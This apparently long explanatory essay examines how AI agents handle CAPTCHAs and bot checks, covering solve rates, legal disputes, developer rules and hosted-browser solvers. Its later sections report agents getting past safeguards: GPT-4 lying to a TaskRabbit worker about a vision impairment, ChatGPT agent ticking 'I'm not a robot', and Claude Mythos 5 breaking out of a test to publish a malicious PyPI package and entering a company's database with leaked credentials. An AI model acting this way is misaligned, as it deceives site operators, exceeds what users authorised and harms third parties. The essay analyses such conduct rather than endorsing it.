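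However, an unseen check may replace one difficulty with another. People who navigate by keyboard hardly move the pointer, and people with a tremor move it unusually. A detector trained mostly on other people's movements could mistake either group for bots, though it is unclear how often this happens. Checks that verify that a device is genuine have a similar problem, because they exclude many Linux users and people with older or custom-built machines.

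### A barrier that better puzzle-solving does not remove

A bot check can block an agent that solves every puzzle if the agent lacks a browser and a history that the website trusts. This is still a capability barrier, but a more intelligent model does not supply that browser or history. The barrier depends as much on where the agent runs as on the agent itself, so the same model may fail on a company's server and pass in its user's own browser.

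If the score is good enough, the agent passes without seeing a puzzle and may not know there was a check. An attempt rate can't describe this case, because the agent neither attempted the check nor declined it. The agent's disposition and its developer's policy matter when the agent can tell that a website is trying to keep programs out and still has a way to continue.

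## If an agent can pass a bot check, what makes it stop?

An agent that can pass a bot check may still stop at it, for reasons unrelated to how hard the check is. The argument runs as follows:

1. A bot check holds an agent by capability only while the agent is unable to pass it.
2. Agents can now pass many bot checks.
3. So at those checks, an agent that stops does so because of its disposition or its developer's policy.

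The first premise is true by the definition of a capability barrier, and the solve rates published since 2024 support the second. The conclusion also assumes that nothing else stopped the agent. Its user may have told it to leave CAPTCHAs alone, or it may wrongly believe that it can't solve them. The user's instruction poses little problem for the conclusion, because it works only on an agent that is disposed to follow instructions. The mistaken belief poses a bigger problem, because an agent that would have solved the CAPTCHA if it had known it could has shown no restraint.

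Developers can also enforce a policy by making the agent unable to break it. For example, a company might build its agent so that it can't click on anything while a CAPTCHA is on the screen. The agent then can't continue, but only because the company decided it shouldn't, and a better model would make no difference, so it makes sense to count this as developer policy.

A pass rate of zero can mean that an agent tried and failed or that it never tried. In the tests by Ousat and colleagues, neither Manus, a commercial agent, nor Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in assistant, passed a single check. Manus often found the CAPTCHA and clicked on it but could not complete it. Comet declined to fill in the login forms, citing concerns about bypassing authentication. It therefore attempted none of the checks on these pages, and the tests don't show whether it could have passed them.

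### How much the attempt rate matters

Multiplying the attempt rate by the solve rate is enough when a check consists only of a puzzle. If the site also scores the visitor's browser and history, it may turn away an agent that has solved the puzzle, so the formula needs a third factor:

share of checks passed = attempt rate × solve rate × (1 − share blocked by other detection)

The solve rate here covers only the puzzle, and the share blocked is the percentage of solved attempts in which the agent was still blocked. If there is no puzzle, the solve rate is 100%.

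The table shows how many of 10,000 checks an agent would pass. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any agent.

| Solve rate | Blocked by other detection | Attempts 10% | Attempts 50% | Attempts 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 93% | 0% | 930 | 4,650 | 9,300 |
| 93% | 90% | 93 | 465 | 930 |

At a solve rate of 1%, the attempt rate hardly matters to the website. Out of 10,000 checks, an agent that tries them all passes 100, and one that tries a tenth of them passes 10. At 93%, the share passed is close to the attempt rate, so the same two agents pass 9,300 and 930, a difference of 8,370. Each extra percentage point of attempts adds 0.01 percentage points of passes in the first row and 0.93 in the second, which is the product of the other two factors.

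The first row is less reassuring when a program can try millions of times. At a solve rate of 1%, ten million attempts would still open 100,000 accounts. This is why the inventors of the CAPTCHA worried about programs that pass only occasionally.

The 93% is close to the 92.6% of sessions that Sivakorn and Gottlieb completed with a program built only to solve CAPTCHAs, whose attempt rate was 100% by design. That figure already includes the sessions that failed because Google stayed suspicious, so anyone who uses it as the solve rate in the formula should leave those sessions out of the last factor to avoid counting them twice. The last factor also describes the whole set-up rather than the model alone. Salman and Bicakci point out that the 2024 solver by Plesner's team typically needed 13 puzzles instead of two after the researchers removed one of the features that made it look human.

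It isn't always clear what counts as an attempt. *BrowserArena* (2025) gave agents 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which reliably showed them a CAPTCHA, and recorded how they responded. Some looked for a way around it, such as a cached copy of the page or the site's version for another country, and one model did this much more often than the others. An agent that reads the cached copy has an attempt rate of zero because it never tries to solve the CAPTCHA, but it has still got around the check. A low attempt rate is therefore good evidence of restraint only if the agent also gives up the task, asks its user, or finishes by a route that the site has left open to programs.

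### Objections to the argument

General models still often fail at sliders, dice and sixteen-square grids, and the agents tested by Ousat and colleagues could not clear the harder hCaptcha puzzles. The argument doesn't cover these cases, because its conclusion is only about checks the agent can pass. How much it covers will depend on how long such puzzles stay too hard for agents, and the evidence on that is mixed. Schneier's post about the Claude model that ran out of time on an odd-shape-out puzzle also mentions unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra finished all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game made of increasingly strange CAPTCHAs.

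An agent can also show that it is willing to try bot checks before it is able to pass them. The Claude model tried, but failed because it lacked the ability. A later model with the same habits and better vision would presumably get through, so a developer has reason to care about the attempt rate while the solve rate is still low.

Unseen detection is a more serious objection because it can block an agent that solves every puzzle, but it blocks some agents much more than others. Of the ready-made agents that Ousat and colleagues tested, only NanoBrowser consistently passed reCAPTCHA v3. NanoBrowser is a browser extension, and it was running in an ordinary copy of Chrome with a signed-in Google account. An assistant that runs errands in its user's own browser works under much the same conditions. Unseen detection is therefore probably weakest against the agents that ordinary people use for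 everyday tasks, and for those agents disposition and policy matter most.

A sceptic could also say that nothing has changed, since anybody could always pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. These services still operate, and Ousat and colleagues found prices between $0.10 and $5 per thousand CAPTCHAs. They also cite an analysis of 22 groups that try stolen passwords in bulk, in which 65% of attacks combined solving services with disguised network addresses.

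This shows that inability to solve CAPTCHAs was a weak barrier long before vision models, and it supports the conclusion. In 2010, most people who could have bought a thousand solutions for $2 never did, so something else was already holding them back. Agents change who makes the decision. A spammer who signs up with a solving service has chosen to get past CAPTCHAs, but someone who asks an agent to renew a parking permit has probably not thought about them, and the agent may decide whether to get past one halfway through the task without telling anyone.

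The most important practical objection is that a developer's policy restrains only the agents that comply with it. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a site gets 1,000 visits from agents whose developers tell them to stop at CAPTCHAs and 1,000 from agents with no such rule. The first group attempts 10% of the checks and the second attempts all of them. Both groups solve 93% of the checks they attempt, and the site has no other way to detect them. The site lets in 93 of the first group and 930 of the second, so agents without a rule make up half of those that arrive and about 91% of those that get through. The check would then mostly keep out the agents that gave the site the least reason for concern.

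Agents already differ enough for this to happen. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* reports that one Claude-based agent refused the same CAPTCHA in 20 separate attempts, while others kept trying to get past it. API Evangelist (2026), a website about the interfaces that programs use to exchange data, objects that a CAPTCHA blocks a developer working through Claude but doesn't stop anyone willing to pay for a solver.

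The best reply is that this gives websites a reason not to rely on CAPTCHAs but doesn't refute the argument. In the example, the agents in the first group do stop because of their developers' rules. The rules may also reduce abuse somewhat, since a spammer who wants to use a well-known commercial agent has to find another tool. That isn't much of an obstacle, though, when CAPTCHA solutions cost $5 or less per thousand.

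Something similar happened with robots.txt, the file a website uses to list pages that crawlers should leave alone. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos et al., 2026) reports that most scrapers respected it and still do, but some early AI bots ignored it and disguised themselves. Many websites responded by treating all automated traffic as malicious, which made access harder even for developers who followed the rules.

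### Does a CAPTCHA forbid automation or abuse?

Whether an agent ought to stop at a bot check depends partly on what the check is meant to block. Suppose an agent booking a restaurant table for a user and a program opening ten thousand email accounts both meet an "I'm not a robot" box. Both ought to stop if the box is meant to block all programs, but only the second has to stop if it is meant to block abuse.

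The two have little else in common. The diner could have made the booking by hand, will probably turn up and pay, and has left a name and telephone number. Nobody could open ten thousand accounts by hand, and the program's owner has good reason not to leave a real name. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), a proposal for checking that a visitor is a genuine AI agent, therefore treats human users, AI agents and scripted abuse as three groups, whereas a CAPTCHA can only pass or fail a visitor.

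The history of the CAPTCHA supports both readings, since its inventors meant it to stop both mass sign-ups and harmless crawlers that some site owners didn't want. A site owner may have installed a CAPTCHA years ago to stop spam, without considering agents.

Several people who write about or sell bot checks prefer the second reading. API Evangelist calls "is this a human" a proxy for "is this accountable". The blogger at joost.blog is angry that CAPTCHAs treat a paying customer's assistant like a script scraping a database. Google Cloud, which sells reCAPTCHA, says the task is now to tell visitors' intentions apart, not just to detect automation. But intent is much harder to test than image recognition. An agent booking one table may look exactly like the first of a thousand agents booking tables for resale.

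### The case for letting delegated agents through

Pattison and colleagues make the fullest case that people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent they have authorised. They reason that the agent uses only the access its user already has. They compare the agent to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient, where blocking the representative means blocking the patient.

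They also consider the obvious reply that a website may stop its customers from lending their access to other people, so it should be able to stop them from lending it to software. They answer that a friend who borrows a subscription gets something the friend would otherwise have had to pay for, whereas an AI agent was never a potential customer. This answer works well for subscriptions but less well for a restaurant, which loses no customer either way and may object to agents because they can hold tables with less effort than people can.

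They would still let websites restrict agents in response to concrete harm, such as fraud or overloaded servers, if no milder measure would work. The restaurant could perhaps allow one booking per telephone number, which would stop hoarding without excluding assistants. Their principle would also permit a ban when the problem is the number of agents. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia, identified itself as an AI when volunteers flagged it, and was banned. One such agent is a small nuisance, but hundreds could overwhelm the volunteers who check new pages.

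Disabled people stand to gain the most from agents that can solve CAPTCHAs. W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the organisation that sets web standards, warns that a CAPTCHA without an accessible alternative shuts some people out altogether. When a picture grid blocks a blind person, the test has wrongly rejected a human, and an agent that can solve it provides the access the website should have provided.

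The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, raises a related worry about letting websites veto their visitors' software. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined, warns that such a veto could extend to password managers and screen readers. This is a fair warning about broad legal rules, but a screen reader, unlike an agent, leaves a person to make each choice on the page.

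### The case for stopping

The EFF wrote its brief for Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Amazon is the most prominent defender of the opposite view. The case is about shopping agents in general, not CAPTCHAs, but the disagreement is the same. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) objected to "disguised or obscured" agents in its store and demanded that Perplexity respect its decisions about them. In a public statement, Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which take orders only for restaurants that agree to take part. Perplexity argues that its agent acts no differently from a person with a web browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

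The courts have so far disagreed. In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon against Perplexity. *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, explains the court's finding that an agent may break the law by using accounts on a site that prohibits agents, even with the account holder's permission. In August an appeals court threw out the resulting injunction. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports the judges' reasoning that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person", so under the federal computer-crime law it is the user who visits Amazon. The judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and to the question of who had gained access, and added that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether an agent should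 respect a refusal.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, sees merit in both sides. Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and Goldman asks why the law shouldn't enforce them. But he also expects website owners to claim more power than such a rule would give them, and thinks ordinary people could break the law by accident if every site could set its own conditions for entry.

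Websites also have a practical reason to be cautious about letting agents in. On websites protected by Cloudflare, crawlers collecting training data produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents acting for users in 2025, according to figures that Pattison and colleagues cite. A website that admits these agents may also admit the crawlers if it can't tell them apart. The blog post *Fighting bots is fighting humans* supports letting an agent through when it fetches a page to answer a user's question, but objects to taking articles for training and to agents that hide what they are.

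### Three different reasons to stop

People arguing about agents and CAPTCHAs often mix up honesty, respect for the site's refusal, and the limits of what the user has authorised. An agent can meet one of these standards and violate another, so it helps to consider them separately.

Honesty is most obviously at stake when an agent ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot". The website uses the tick as evidence that a person is present, so the agent misleads the site's operator. One defence is that the agent is only a tool and the statement belongs to the user, who is not a robot. That might work as a reading of the words, but the operator is still misled. People can support letting agents through without defending the tick. Pattison and colleagues, for example, would require agents to identify themselves, and on this point they agree with Amazon.

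An agent can also solve a puzzle without deceiving anybody. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every request it sends, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. If such an agent solves a slider puzzle, a website operator who checks the signature can tell which agent solved it. The agent then doesn't have to stop to be honest, although the operator may still not want it on the site.

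An agent that respects a site's refusal would stop even at a barrier it could pass. In *Craigslist v. 3Taps*, a 2013 case about a company that copied classified ads, the judge called blocking a network address an imperfect barrier but still "a clear signal" that access was over, in a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy. By the same reasoning, a CAPTCHA that an agent can easily solve might still be a signal to keep out. However, Craigslist had told 3Taps by name that it was not welcome for any purpose. A CAPTCHA is a much weaker signal than a written ban on agents, because it appears to everybody and the site's owner may have meant only to stop spam.

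The main disagreement is probably over how far an agent should defer to a weak signal. Pattison and colleagues argue about what websites should be allowed to refuse, and they may be right that many refusals are unjustified, but it doesn't follow that an agent should override one. An agent looking at a CAPTCHA usually doesn't know how much spam the site receives or whether a milder measure would work, so it can't judge well whether the restriction is reasonable.

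The agent is also limited by what the user has authorized. Somebody who asks for a table on Friday has not asked the agent to open an account under an invented name or pay a solving service, even if the restaurant wouldn't mind. The user may also be penalized for what the agent does. Pattison and colleagues report that X's head of product threatened to ban users who experimented with automated access, and the appeals court left Amazon free to enforce its terms against its own customers. A user may accept that risk for a rare concert ticket but not for a restaurant booking, and the agent can't know without asking. If the user explicitly tells the agent to go ahead, this reason for stopping no longer applies, but the other two still do.

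A hand-off deals with most of these problems, because a person ticks the box and knows that the agent has reached a check. It doesn't resolve the conflict with a site that bans agents outright, because the agent continues using the site after the person passes the check. It also fails the users with the strongest claim to an agent's help, such as a blind person who can't solve the picture grid that the agent hands back.

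## What do developers tell their agents to do at a CAPTCHA?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published rules that an agent should stop at a CAPTCHA and turn to its user. Some rules require the user to solve the CAPTCHA, while others let the agent solve it once the user agrees. Some are also much easier than others for an outsider to remove, depending on where the company has put them.

### Where a rule can sit

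A company can put a rule in the model's training, in its system instructions, in a separate program that checks its actions, or in the terms of use.

In training, the developer rewards the model for stopping at CAPTCHAs, or shows it examples of stopping, until it tends to stop without a reminder. Only the company that trains the model can change this training, unless it has released the model for others to train further. Training makes stopping likely but not certain. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that Operator, a browser agent launched in January 2025, asked for the user's confirmation 92% of the time on average across 607 test tasks involving risky actions, such as sending an email. The system card doesn't mention CAPTCHAs, and the rate for them may have been different.

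System instructions are text that the model receives before the user's request. The agent's developer writes them. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT, but many other companies build agents on a rented model and write their own instructions. Changing the instructions takes minutes and needs no retraining, and it can weaken what the model learned in training. OpenAI warns in the system card that developers who can edit these instructions are more likely to get the model to do things its policy forbids.

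An action checker is separate software that examines each step the model proposes before it happens. Google's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Gemini models, describes one that can allow an action, require the user's confirmation or block it. However, the developer's program carries out the clicks, so the check works only if that program acts on the result. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a checker in the company's Chrome extension that compares each action with the user's original request. This comparison might not stop the agent from solving a CAPTCHA, since a booking the user requested may require it. The checker would also need a rule about CAPTCHAs.

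Developers can also write a much stricter checker themselves. In a sample program from OpenAI, an agent fills in a form for a visitor's badge. The program lets the agent type one name into one field and click one button. It blocks everything else, so the agent couldn't click on a CAPTCHA, whatever its training or instructions.

A company's terms of use apply to the customer, not the model. A customer who breaks them may lose access, but usually only afterward. Anthropic has a team that monitors for violations, according to its *Usage Policy*, and Google refers Gemini developers to its list of prohibited uses.

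Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* has no rule on CAPTCHAs. The closest rule forbids running multiple accounts to evade detection or get around a platform's safeguards, and another forbids manipulating online polls. These rules would have covered the students who stuffed the Slashdot poll in 1999, but would not cover an agent that solves one CAPTCHA to book a table.

OpenAI's guidelines for Operator told users not to mislead others about how much they were dealing with an agent rather than a person. Letting the agent tick "I'm not a robot" arguably breaks this rule, though OpenAI did not say so. The guidelines also banned users from bypassing protective measures, but only those in OpenAI's own services.

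### Google's sample instruction

Google's guide includes a sample system instruction that developers can copy. It forbids the model from trying to solve or bypass a CAPTCHA or any other check that a user is human, "even if you are capable". But the same entry requires the model to ask the user to confirm "before performing these actions", so it is unclear what the user would be confirming.

The entry could mean that the user has to solve the CAPTCHA, or that the model may not solve it until the user gives permission. The rest of the wording fits the second reading better. For forbidden actions in general, the sample tells the model to explain what is needed and ask the user for "confirmation to proceed". It likewise forbids the model to accept terms of service, then requires it to ask first. For obstacles that the model is technically unable to get past, the sample instead tells it to ask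 the user "to take over", and Google could have used those words for CAPTCHAs too. A model could reasonably follow either reading, so a developer who wants a real ban should probably rewrite the entry.

As of late October 2026, Google's action checker had seven built-in categories, including payments, messages and legal agreements, but none for bot checks. It requires the user to take over at a cookie banner, but a CAPTCHA alone doesn't trigger it. The category for creating accounts would interrupt an agent at many sign-up forms, where CAPTCHAs are common, but not at a search page or a login. Developers can also switch off some categories.

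Google, which runs reCAPTCHA, has published a CAPTCHA rule that has no effect until a developer copies it into an agent. The developer can edit the rule or leave it out.

### OpenAI's hand-off and approval rules

OpenAI published its first rule on CAPTCHAs in *Introducing Operator* (2025). The company said it had trained the agent to ask its user to take over at CAPTCHAs, as it also did for logins and payment details. OpenAI's research page about the model behind Operator describes a weaker rule, in which the model asks for confirmation before responding to a CAPTCHA. Under that rule, the agent may solve the puzzle itself after getting permission, instead of leaving it to a person.

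The weaker version reappeared in OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers who build their own agents. An edition from earlier in 2026, written for GPT-5.4, sorted risky actions into three levels:

- **The user must take over.** This level covered the last step of changing a password and getting past a paywall or a browser's security warning.
- **The agent must ask immediately before acting.** CAPTCHAs were here, along with deleting data, sending messages and confirming payments.
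- **Permission in the original request is enough.** This was the rule for logging in to a site and passing an age check.

A user of such an agent could not approve all CAPTCHAs in advance, but could approve each one as it came up and let the agent solve it. OpenAI evidently saw a paywall as a stronger refusal of access than a CAPTCHA, perhaps because bypassing a paywall costs the site money.

The guide was more permissive than Operator about both CAPTCHAs and logins. This may reflect growing trust in the models, or just the different purposes of the two documents. The Operator document described OpenAI's own product, while the guide advised outside developers, who could be stricter or ignore the advice. OpenAI's ready-made wording for system instructions didn't mention CAPTCHAs, so developers who wanted the rule had to write it themselves.

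By late November 2026, OpenAI had rewritten the guide. The new version has no list of levels and refers developers to separate guidance on confirmation and consent.

### Anthropic's ban and Microsoft's draft

Anthropic has the shortest rule. *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for the company's browser extension, lists "bypassing captchas" as one of four things that Claude may not do. The others are trading stocks, entering sensitive data and collecting images of faces.

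The list of forbidden actions may not be absolute. It includes entering sensitive information, but elsewhere on the page Anthropic says Claude asks for confirmation before doing so. Anthropic also doesn't define "bypassing" or say whether training, instructions or the action checker enforces the ban. Users can choose to approve every action, and a company's administrators can limit which sites Claude visits, but Anthropic lists no setting that lifts the ban on bypassing CAPTCHAs.

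According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, when Claude Code is working in Chrome and reaches a login page or a CAPTCHA, it pauses and asks the user to deal with it by hand. The user has no option to let Claude solve the CAPTCHA. A lack of ability can't fully explain this rule, since Claude Code solved nearly all the nine-picture puzzles in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's test.

Anthropic gives less specific advice to developers who build their own agents on Claude. The security precautions in its *Computer use tool* recommend asking a person to confirm steps that need consent, such as accepting cookies, making payments or agreeing to terms of service. The examples don't include CAPTCHAs. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a firmer rule in its own product than in its advice to outside developers.

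Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, includes the more general principle that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, according to THE Journal, a technology magazine. An agent that followed the draft would presumably stop at a CAPTCHA if it understood it as a rule against programs, but might carry on if it thought the site only wanted to keep out spam.

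### How a hand-off works

In a hand-off, the agent recognises the CAPTCHA in its latest screenshot, stops clicking and asks the user to solve it. The user takes control of the browser, solves the CAPTCHA and gives control back. The agent then takes a new screenshot, because the page has probably changed, and continues the task.

Google shows developers how to add a function that the model can call to return control to the user and give its reason. Google's example involves a login code on a phone, but the same function would work for a CAPTCHA. An agent with no way to reach its user can't follow a rule to ask them, so it can only give up or break the rule.

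How the user takes over also depends on where the browser runs. Operator's browser ran remotely, so the user had to take control of it first. OpenAI promised not to take screenshots of anything the user entered while in control. Claude in Chrome works in a visible window of the user's own browser, so the user can click on the puzzle directly.

The main drawback of a hand-off is that somebody has to be there. An agent that meets a CAPTCHA at midnight may wait until morning, and the puzzle will have expired by then. Asking for approval interrupts the user just as much and saves them only the effort of solving the puzzle. Solving it takes most people a few seconds, and saving that time seems a poor reason to have a program tick "I'm not a robot". For a blind user facing a picture grid, however, OpenAI's rule for developers would work better than Anthropic's, because the agent could solve the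 puzzle once the user approved.

A hand-off may also fail after the user passes the check. In *Grok Bot agent computer blocked by Cloudflare/hCaptcha on Suno; Create often silent-fails* (2026), a bug report on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user describes using an agent to make music on the website Suno. The user took over, cleared Cloudflare's check and handed control back, but afterwards the button to create a song often did nothing. This might have been an ordinary fault, or the site might have kept checking the visitor after the hand-off, as Cloudflare's Precursor does.

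### When the browser solves the CAPTCHA

An agent can get past a CAPTCHA without the model solving it. Many developers rent their agents' browsers from hosting companies, some of which solve CAPTCHAs automatically. An observer may not notice whether the model or the hosting company solved the CAPTCHA.

In October 2025, Google released a version of Gemini designed to operate computers, and the browser company Browserbase hosted a public demonstration. The software developer Simon Willison asked Gemini to find the day's most controversial post on Hacker News. It went first to Google's search page, which showed it a CAPTCHA and let it through after a few rounds of puzzles. Willison (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use can solve Google’s own CAPTCHAs*, credited the model with getting past the check. He noted that Google's documentation for the model mentioned asking users about high-stakes actions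 but didn't mention CAPTCHAs.

Willison then learned that Browserbase had its own CAPTCHA solver. A longer video showed this solver completing the puzzles while Gemini was still working out what to do. Willison (2025) withdrew the post, deleted the social media messages about it and published a correction.

According to the log in the withdrawn post, Gemini tried to deal with the CAPTCHA without asking its user in this one case. It identified squares with motorcycles and planned to click them, then decided to press "skip" because it couldn't select several squares at once. In the next step it noticed that its click had missed. The log is no evidence that Gemini could have solved the puzzle, although anyone who watched only the screen would have recorded a successful attempt by the model.

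VentureBeat's *Google's AI can now surf the web for you, click on buttons* also credits Gemini with completing a Google CAPTCHA in a test on Browserbase's website, but the browser service probably solved it. Researchers who test agents on rented browsers need to rule out this possibility before they attribute a solve rate to a model.

The case also exposes a weakness in the developers' rules, which apply to the model but not to the software around it. Browserless, another hosting company, tells customers that its service solves reCAPTCHA during form submission, and gives them a prompt to make Claude Code wait while it does. Claude Code then gets through with an attempt rate of zero. For the website, the result is the same as if the model had solved the puzzle itself.

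Browser Use's *Claude Code* contrasts Claude in Chrome, which pauses at CAPTCHAs for the user to handle, with the company's own cloud browsers, which it advertises as including CAPTCHA solving. Anthropic's rule covers its own extension, and a customer can get a different result by connecting the same assistant to another browser.

Developers who use OpenAI's models can face the same problem. OpenAI's current guide lists Browserbase and Browser Use among the services that can host an agent's browser. A developer could tell the model to ask the user before solving any CAPTCHA, but the host might solve it first, and the user would never be asked. OpenAI advises developers to put controls in the application and the browser environment as well as in the model's instructions. For CAPTCHAs, that would mean choosing a host that doesn't solve them, or turning off the host's solver if the host allows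 it.

The table lists the published rules, followed by the hosting services for comparison.

| Company | Rule or feature | Where it sits | Who can override it | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Never solve CAPTCHAs, but ask the user to confirm | Sample system instruction | The developer, by editing or omitting it; possibly the user, by confirming | Oct 2026 |
| OpenAI (Operator) | Ask the user to take over | Training | OpenAI, by retraining the model | Jan 2025 |
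| OpenAI (developer guide) | Ask the user immediately before solving | Advice to developers | The developer, by ignoring it; the user, by approving each CAPTCHA | Earlier in 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude in Chrome) | No bypassing of CAPTCHAs | Product rule, with no stated layer | Anthropic; it lists no setting for users | Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic (Claude Code with Chrome) | Pause and let the user handle it | Product design | Anthropic; customers can avoid it by using another browser service | Oct 2026 |
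| Microsoft | Fail the task rather than work around the rules | Draft code of conduct, not yet in training | Microsoft | Sept 2026 |
| Browserbase, as described by Willison | Solves CAPTCHAs automatically | Hosted browser | The developer, by choosing another host | Oct 2025 |
| Browser Use | Advertises CAPTCHA solving | Hosted browser | The developer, by choosing another host | Undated |
| Browserless | Solves reCAPTCHA while the agent waits | Hosted browser | The developer, by choosing another host | Undated |

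## What have agents done when a bot check stood in their way?

Most well-known agents should stop at a CAPTCHA or turn to the user, according to their developers' rules. But in the cases that became public, agents carried on. Some of these cases are better evidence than others of what an agent is inclined to do, because people steered some agents more than others and the agents differed in what they could solve.

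### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

OpenAI described the oldest case in GPT-4's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks published in March 2023. During a test before the release, GPT-4 could not solve a CAPTCHA, so it wrote to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker sent back the solution.

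GPT-4 could not solve the CAPTCHA alone, but it could get past it by hiring a human. In effect, it used the same kind of paid solving service that spammers had used since the 2000s. Counting only the puzzles it solved itself would give it a solve rate of zero, even though it got the answer it needed.

The French website Assistouest tells the story as one of GPT-4 inside an autonomous agent and leaves out the testers. They came from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to look for dangerous abilities. They gave GPT-4 its task and prompted it to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. OpenAI's account doesn't make clear who thought of hiring a worker, so it is hard to tell how much of the plan was the model's own. The case supports the claim that GPT-4 would deceive a person to finish an assigned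 task, because the worker's question was unscripted and GPT-4 lied when it could have answered truthfully. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-4 would have looked for a way past a CAPTCHA if nobody had been testing for that.

### A tick in Cloudflare's box

In July 2025, shortly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a Reddit user called Logkn posted two screenshots of it at work. According to Futurism, the agent was filling in a form on a website for converting links when Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box appeared. The agent, which describes its steps to the user as it goes, wrote that it would tick the box and added, "This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot." It then moved on to the "Convert" button.

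No image puzzle appeared. The browser passed whatever else Cloudflare measured, and the agent only had to tick a box. PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'* points out that Cloudflare's check can require nothing more. The screenshots therefore don't show that the agent could see or reason well enough to solve a CAPTCHA.

The screenshots are better evidence about disposition because the agent had an easy alternative. It could have asked its user to tick the box, as OpenAI had trained its earlier agent, Operator, to do at CAPTCHAs. It also described the check's purpose correctly, so it had not mistaken the box for an ordinary part of the form. The agent may have clicked because its training covered picture puzzles better than lone checkboxes, or because the user had told it to click through any checks. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT agent casually brushes aside ‘I am not a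 robot’ captcha* notes that Logkn gave no background on the task, so the screenshots can't rule out such an instruction.

The agent didn't behave the same way for everyone. One person who replied to Logkn said it had refused to do a CAPTCHA. Another had asked an AI to create a server on the chat platform Discord, which promptly banned the user. Outside testers later got ChatGPT agent to solve image CAPTCHAs against its rules.

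### Claude Mythos 5 at PyPI's registration page

The record is much fuller for Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, because Anthropic published the transcript. The model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, built by an outside firm called Irregular, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left a connection open. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look. As usual in such tests, Anthropic had left out the safeguards that block hacking in its released products, though the model still had its safety training.

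The model decided to win by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. This required an account, and PyPI's registration page had bot protection. At action 81 of 1,881, the model remarked in its written reasoning that this protection "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that, if so, publishing the package would be "NOT okay". But it concluded that it was probably in a simulation, because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, though they were genuine, and because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

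The bot check gave the model good reason to think it had left the exercise. The model treated the check only as a clue about where it was and did not consider that PyPI might be refusing access to programs. This would have been reasonable in a real simulation, since a CAPTCHA in a hacking exercise is presumably there to be beaten. The model's mistake was to decide so quickly whether it was still in the exercise and then hardly reconsider.

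The model took more than 1,300 further actions before it published anything. It tried one email provider after another, looked for a phone number to register with, and briefly tried to get money to pay for one. It eventually found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, opened an account and published three versions of the package. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that examine new packages. One company's system leaked login details, which the model used to enter that company's database.

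### How long the CAPTCHAs held the model

Several news reports presented the same episode as a victory for the CAPTCHA. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) described the model as stumped, and Dellinger's (2026) report was titled *AI Models Can Crack Everything But CAPTCHAs*. Both relied on the 1,022-page transcript. Colin Fraser, a data scientist who read through it, estimated that attempts to solve CAPTCHAs made up "like 95%" of it.

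That was an impression posted on social media, and it is probably too high. According to Anthropic's timeline, the model met PyPI's bot protection at action 81 and published the package at around action 1,395, so registration took up about 70% of the run, including the search for email providers and phone numbers. But the timeline has no landmark between actions 560 and 1,395, and a long struggle with CAPTCHAs would fit there. CAPTCHAs could also take up more of the text than of the actions, because the model wrote so much about each puzzle. The incident runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. If the actions were about equally long, registration took roughly 7 to 24 hours.

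The puzzles that caused trouble are easy for people. InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the most detail. The model easily read a distorted-text image, which contradicts Dellinger's joke that machines can't read squiggly letters. It struggled with hCaptcha's odd-one-out pictures, where it compared nearly identical crocodiles and frogs at great length and searched for a cat among gorillas. It often took more than two minutes, and by then the challenge had expired.

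Slowness may also explain why the website rejected some answers that the model thought were right. At one point the model suspected that the test was "broken by design" and wrote, "SO WHAT THE HELL IS WRONG WITH THE ANSWERS?" If InternetUA is correct, the website was rejecting its answers for arriving late, even after the model had learned to solve the pictures. GPT-5 had failed many reCAPTCHA trials for the same reason a year earlier. Mythos 5 also lost track of its progress. Fraser noticed that it spent half an hour on CAPTCHAs for an email address it had already created.

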